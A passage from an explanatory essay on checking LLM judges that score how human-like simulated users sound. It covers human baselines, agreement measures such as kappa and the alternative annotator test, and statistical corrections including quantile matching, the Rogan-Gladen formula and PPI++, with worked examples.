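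The human conversations also changed the diagnosis of the failures. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people, matched for difficulty. They blamed the assistant alone for 22 of the simulated failures but only 11 of the failures with people. They blamed the customer alone for 18 of the simulated failures and 28 of those with people, often because of a misunderstanding or an instruction that the person followed only in part. A team that studied only the simulated failures would concentrate on the assistant's mistakes in carrying out requests. The failures with people suggest that the team should also work on helping customers who are unclear or leave something out.

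## How do these baselines compare with correcting a judge by human labels?

A baseline shows how a judge scores texts of known origin, such as real users' conversations. Human labels show whether the judge's scores match people's ratings of the same texts. Suppose a judge treats typing errors as a sign of a real user. It scores real conversations high and formulaic ones low, so its baselines look as they should. But it also gives a high score to a proxy that adds typing errors to stilted messages, and only human ratings would reveal the mistake.

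A developer with human labels still needs a human baseline. If raters say that 60% of a proxy's conversations sound human, the developer needs to know how often they would say the same of real users, who passed only 67% of the time in one of the Turing tests.

### MirrorBench's check against people

Hathidara and colleagues had blinded human annotators score some of the conversations that Claude-4-Sonnet had judged. They then calculated Spearman's rank correlation between the two sets of scores:

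| Proxy and dataset | Similarity | Pairwise choice | Conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro on ChatbotArena | 0.697 | 0.608 | 100 |
| GPT-4o on ClariQ | 0.686 | 0.596 | 50 |
| Claude-4-Sonnet on OASST1 | 0.624 | 0.671 | 50 |
| GPT-4o on OASST1 | 0.607 | 0.532 | 50 |

They call the ChatbotArena result strong for similarity and moderate for pairwise choice, which they consider harder to annotate. All eight correlations are far above zero, so the judge clearly responds to something that people notice too. But 50 conversations are too few to estimate a correlation precisely. The 95% interval around 0.532 runs from about 0.30 to 0.71, so the table can't show whether the judge is more reliable for one proxy than for another.

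Each correlation also covers a single proxy. If Claude-4-Sonnet added 0.1 to the similarity score of every conversation by its own proxy, the 0.624 would stay the same. The check can't rule out that kind of self-preference, and it doesn't show that people would rank the six proxies as the judge does. Showing that would require the annotators to score several proxies on the same scale, so their averages could be compared with the judge's.

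### A correlation says nothing about the level

As the essay study showed, a judge's correlation with human scores doesn't measure how harsh it is. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a judge that scores 0.3 points too low on a scale from 0 to 1. Its correlation with human scores could be 0.95 while its agreement with them is only 0.45, on a measure where 1 is perfect.

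Real judges can also have similar rank correlations with human ratings but differ in agreement. In *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations*, Züfle, Schmidtová and colleagues (2026) had language models rate how successful recorded conversations between strangers were, and compared the ratings with the participants' own survey answers. Two of the models that read transcripts had rank correlations of 0.28 and 0.24. On Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that also penalises differences in level, they scored 0.25 and 0.07.

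In Sood's comparison of two models, GPT-4.1-nano's average score was 0.840 and GPT-5's was 0.754. The two sets of scores were positively correlated, but using GPT-4.1-nano's scores to predict GPT-5's was slightly less accurate than guessing the average every time.

### Agreement between people as a baseline for the judge

A judge can't be expected to match every rater when the raters don't match each other. How well people agree is therefore a baseline for the judge's agreement with them, and the usual measure is Cohen's kappa:

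κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P_o is the share of cases in which two raters agree, and P_e is the share in which they would agree by chance. Suppose two people each decide that 80 of 100 conversations sound human, and they give the same verdict on 84. By chance they would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%. Kappa is therefore (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.5, which indicates much weaker agreement than the raw 84% suggests.

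Han and colleagues used kappa to test 54 judges on 1,994 answers to factual questions. Each judge and three experts compared every answer with a correct one and scored it 0, 0.5 or 1. The experts' average kappa with one another was 0.801. Thirty-six judges had a correlation of at least 0.80 with the experts' average score, but only 27 of them also agreed with individual experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another, or better. GPT-4o met the correlation threshold with 0.818, but its kappa with the experts, 0.728, was too low for it to be among the 27.

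"About as well" meant no more than one standard deviation below the human average. That standard deviation comes from just three pairs of experts, so the cut-off is rough. 18 judges would have qualified with a cut-off of half a standard deviation, and 33 with a cut-off of 1.96 standard deviations.

Four judges agreed with the experts noticeably more than the experts agreed with one another. This can happen because a judge close to the consensus avoids each person's mistakes. If three people each give the right yes-or-no verdict 90% of the time, independently, any two of them agree 82% of the time, while a perfect judge agrees with each of them 90% of the time. Han and colleagues point out that high agreement could also come from a judge that ignores subtleties that people reasonably disagree about.

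The 0.801 figure comes from a task with correct answers, so it can't be used for human-likeness, where people probably agree less. A developer has to measure agreement on the actual task.

### Could the judge replace one of the raters?

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turn this baseline into a yes-or-no test. It needs at least three human raters and usually 50 to 100 items. The developer leaves out one rater and checks, item by item, whether the judge or that rater is closer to the remaining raters. The judge beats the rater if a significance test supports:

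share(judge at least as close) > share(rater at least as close) − ε

The allowance ε reflects the lower cost of a judge. Calderon and colleagues set it to 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts. The developer repeats the comparison for every rater, and the judge passes if it beats at least half of them.

Raw accuracy can be misleading. GPT-4o passed when classifying the relationship between two words into one of 16 categories, even though it matched the majority label only 38% of the time. When it had to pick the better of two chatbot conversations, it matched the majority 68% of the time but failed. People also disagreed a great deal about the word pairs, so 38% was good compared with how people did. The conversation set had only 120 items, which also made it harder to pass.

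The test works best when the same raters label many items, which is rare when hundreds of crowd workers label a few each. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, avoid this requirement. They repeatedly draw three human labels per item, replace one with the judge's label, and compare the agreement of the mixed panel with that of the human one. The judge passes if, with 95% confidence:

R_mixed > R_human − 0.1 × (1 − R_human)

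R is Krippendorff's alpha for the whole panel. If people agree at 0.40, the mixed panel has to stay above 0.34.

Across 18 models and 20 datasets, judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations, or 95 when each used its best prompting method. The dataset mattered most, with every judge passing on restaurant reviews and none on persuasiveness. The test often needed only about 100 items. It worked well on an image dataset with known correct labels, passing 8 of the 9 combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people and none of the 36 that were less accurate.

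When people barely agree, almost any judge can replace a rater without lowering agreement further. Omar and colleagues found in simulations that random labels begin to pass once human agreement falls below 0.1, and they recommend the test only when it is at least 0.2. This is a problem for user proxies, because the more convincing a proxy is, the harder it is for raters to tell it from a real person, and the less they will agree. Developers who want to validate a judge should therefore include some poor proxies among the labelled conversations.

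### Matching the mean and spread

A judge whose scores are too high or too low on average may still be useful after a correction. Suppose a developer has 800 conversations from one proxy. Human raters score a random 200 of them from 0 to 1 for similarity to real users, and the judge scores all 800.

The simplest correction gives the judge's scores the same average and standard deviation as the raters':

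corrected = M_h + (S_h / S_j) × (score − M_j)

M_h and S_h are the raters' average and standard deviation on the 200 conversations, and M_j and S_j are the judge's. If the raters average 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.20, and the judge averages 0.70 with 0.10, a judge score of 0.75 becomes 0.50 + 2 × 0.05, or 0.60. A judge score of 1 becomes 1.10, which is off the scale.

Züfle and colleagues recommend this method with a fixed set of 32 conversations, which any new judge can score. They measured how far a judge's scores would have to move, on average, to match the distribution of people's scores. On conversations outside the set, the method reduced this distance from 0.69 to 0.48.

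Even random numbers would match people's scores perfectly in mean and spread after this correction, so a match doesn't show that a judge reaches the same verdicts as people. Züfle and colleagues applied their corrections to a second dataset, in which callers booked or changed flights with a human agent or one of four AI systems. The average distance between different judges' overall scores fell from 1.44 to 0.29, which put the judges on nearly the same scale. But when judging which of two agents sounded more human, the best judge agreed with the raters' majority 67.2% of the time, and most were close to chance. Individual raters reached 86.7%, and picking the shorter conversation got 60.4%. The judges were fairly small open-weight models, and stronger ones may do better, but correcting their scale would not have helped any of them choose the more human-sounding agent.

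### Matching quantiles

A straight line can't repair a judge that is accurate at the bottom of the scale and lenient at the top. Quantile matching can, because it replaces each judge score with the human score of the same rank:

corrected = F_h⁻¹(F_j(score))

F_j(score) is the share of the judge's scores at or below that value, and F_h⁻¹ gives the human score with the same share at or below it. In the example, if 80% of the judge's scores are at most 0.75 and 80% of the raters' scores are at most 0.65, then 0.75 becomes 0.65. The corrected score always stays within the range of the raters' scores.

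Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Quantiles, Not Points*, compared a version of this method with 16 others on five datasets with human scores from 1 to 5. It ranked first overall, with a median error on new items of 0.53 points, 31% less than that of the raw scores. Pooled across methods, the median rank correlation with people was 0.494 both before and after correction. The corrections moved the scores closer to people's without changing the order of the items.

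Therefore, no correction of this kind can fix a judge that gives most texts the same score, because tied texts all get the same new score.

Stopping after 200 labels left each method's error about 5 to 6% above its lowest, and stopping after 100 left it about 9% above. More labels didn't help with BiGGen Bench, a dataset in which every item has its own rubric. No method worked well there because a single correction had to cover many different relationships between the judge and the raters. Subasic and colleagues advise fitting a separate correction for each task or rubric, so MirrorBench's similarity score and rubric verdict would need one each.

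### Correcting a pass rate

A rubric verdict is either yes or no, so there is no spread to match. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, correct the pass rate with a formula that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Here p is the judge's pass rate, q₁ is the share of human-passed conversations that the judge also passes, and q₀ is the share of human-failed conversations that the judge also fails. The result, θ, estimates the pass rate that people would have given.

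Suppose the raters pass 120 of the 200 labelled conversations. The judge passes 108 of those 120, so q₁ is 0.9, and fails 56 of the other 80, so q₀ is 0.7. It passes 66% of the 600 unlabelled conversations. The corrected rate is (0.66 + 0.7 − 1) / 0.6, or 60%.

This correction uses the same arithmetic as rescaling a score between two baselines. The lower anchor is the judge's pass rate on conversations that people reject (0.3), the upper anchor is its pass rate on conversations that people accept (0.9), and 0.66 lies 60% of the way between them. But here raters sort the texts by how they sound, whereas for a baseline the developer sorts them by where they came from.

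The correction has the same weakness when the anchors are close together. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) recommends reporting the distance between them, q₀ + q₁ − 1, which statisticians call Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. With a J of 0.1, an error of one percentage point in the judge's pass rate becomes an error of ten points in the corrected rate.

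Even with a J of 0.6, correcting the judge's scores makes the estimate considerably less precise. Lee and colleagues' confidence intervals account for uncertainty in both the labelled and the unlabelled sample. In the example, the corrected pass rate of 60% has a 95% margin of error of about 11 percentage points. The raters' own pass rate on the 200 labelled conversations is also 60%, with a margin of only 7 points, so the developer would have got a more precise estimate from the human labels alone.

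A method called PPI++ uses both kinds of evidence:

θ = people's pass rate on labelled texts + λ × (judge's pass rate on the rest − judge's pass rate on labelled texts)

The weight λ shrinks towards zero as the judge gets worse, so a poor judge does little harm. In the example, the judge passes 66% of both groups and the estimate stays at 60%. The margin of error falls to about 6 points, one point lower than with the labels alone. A judge with a J of 0.6 therefore adds little to 200 labels from the proxy under test.

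### When one correction serves two models

The older formula appeals to developers because it might let them measure the judge's error rates once and then correct the scores of any number of proxies without further labels. This works if the error rates are the same for every proxy. Fiedler tested this shortcut using two language models to judge two models' answers to questions from MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions with known answers.

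On the biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The estimates of that difference were:

| | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| One shared correction | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Same formula, separate corrections | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
| PPI++, separate corrections | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |

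With the shared correction, both judges put the weaker model far ahead, and neither 95% interval was close to the true difference. Separate corrections with the same formula gave intervals too wide to be useful. PPI++ got the direction right but overestimated the difference.

The reason is visible in the formula. When two models share q₀ and q₁, most of the terms cancel in the comparison:

θ_A − θ_B = (p_A − p_B) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

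A shared correction can only enlarge the raw difference. If the raw scores put the wrong model ahead, as they did here, the correction widens its lead. Mistral Large had a J of 0.382 on Qwen's answers but only 0.094 on Gemma's, so it could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Dividing the raw difference of −12.7 by 0.382 gives about −33, the figure in the table.

Fiedler suggests comparing J between the models before sharing a correction. This check gave a clear warning in biology but not in mathematics, where the difference in J was small enough to be chance. The two models were practically tied in mathematics, with a true difference of 0.3 points, but the shared correction put Qwen ahead by 8.9 points with one judge and 5.7 with the other, and both intervals excluded zero. PPI++ gave differences of less than one point.

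### The same risk with shared baselines

Proxies that share two baselines are in the same position, because the anchors cancel in the same way:

r_A − r_B = (s_A − s_B) / (U − L)

Any error the judge makes about one proxy but not the other directly distorts the comparison, and the distortion is larger when the anchors are close together.

To continue the example, suppose the judge passes 78% of real users' conversations, 36% of those by a proxy without a goal, and 66% of those by the proxy under test. The tested proxy is then 71% of the way from the proxy without a goal to real users. If the judge's error rates are the same for all three sources, correcting with human labels changes the pass rates to 80%, 10% and 60%, but the tested proxy is still 71% of the way. The baselines therefore give the correct position without human labels when the error rates are equal.

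Suppose raters also pass proxy B 60% of the time, but the judge is biased toward B's chatty style and passes half of the conversations that people reject instead of 30%. B's pass rate is then 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 74%, and B seems to have covered 90% of the distance. The rescaled scores show B leading by 19 points, even though raters pass both proxies equally often. Self-preference would have the same effect if B were built on the judge's model.

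The developer has to keep the shared baselines and have people label some conversations from each proxy to see whether the judge's errors are similar across proxies. If each proxy had its own baselines, the proxies' positions would no longer be comparable.

Sharing a baseline across datasets is even riskier, and easier to avoid. If real users pass 78% of the time in long chats and 60% in terse web searches, a proxy that passes 58% of the time on searches is close to parity. It would seem to be 20 points short if it were compared with the chat baseline. Benchmarks built from real conversations already contain the human text for each dataset, so a separate baseline for each requires only more judge calls.

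### Costs and uses

| | What it takes | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Self-comparison | Judge calls | Whether the judge invents differences between copies |
| Real users and a proxy without a goal as anchors | Judge calls and existing conversations | Where a proxy falls on this judge's scale |
| Test of whether the judge can replace a rater | Three or more ratings for each of about 100 conversations | Whether the judge agrees with people about as well as they agree with one another |
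| Correction of scores or pass rates | About 100 to 200 labelled conversations per task, and per proxy if the developer compares proxies | An estimate of the score that people would have given |

Baselines take little extra work, except those from different people with the same goal, which require someone to hold extra conversations.

If a developer changes the judge, the old human labels remain valid, and the new judge only has to score the same texts. Labels from other proxies may not apply to a new proxy, though the human baseline is still valid. At 200 labels per proxy, MirrorBench's six proxies would require 1,200 labels for a single score on a single dataset.

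It makes sense to run the baselines first, because paying for labels to correct the judge is pointless if it can't separate real users from a proxy without a goal. If it can, the baselines may be enough for routine work, such as checking whether a new version of a proxy is much worse. Claims that a proxy sounds as human as people do, or that one good proxy beats another, also need labels.

Those labels should also cover real users' conversations, mixed in with the proxy's so that raters don't know which is which. A developer with 200 ratings could use half on each. If raters passed 80 of the 100 real conversations and 60 of the 100 proxy conversations, the gap would be 20 points, with a margin of error of about 12 points, and estimating it wouldn't require the judge. Comparing the judge's scores with the human ratings on the same 200 conversations would then show whether the judge makes the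 same mistakes about real users as it does about the proxy.
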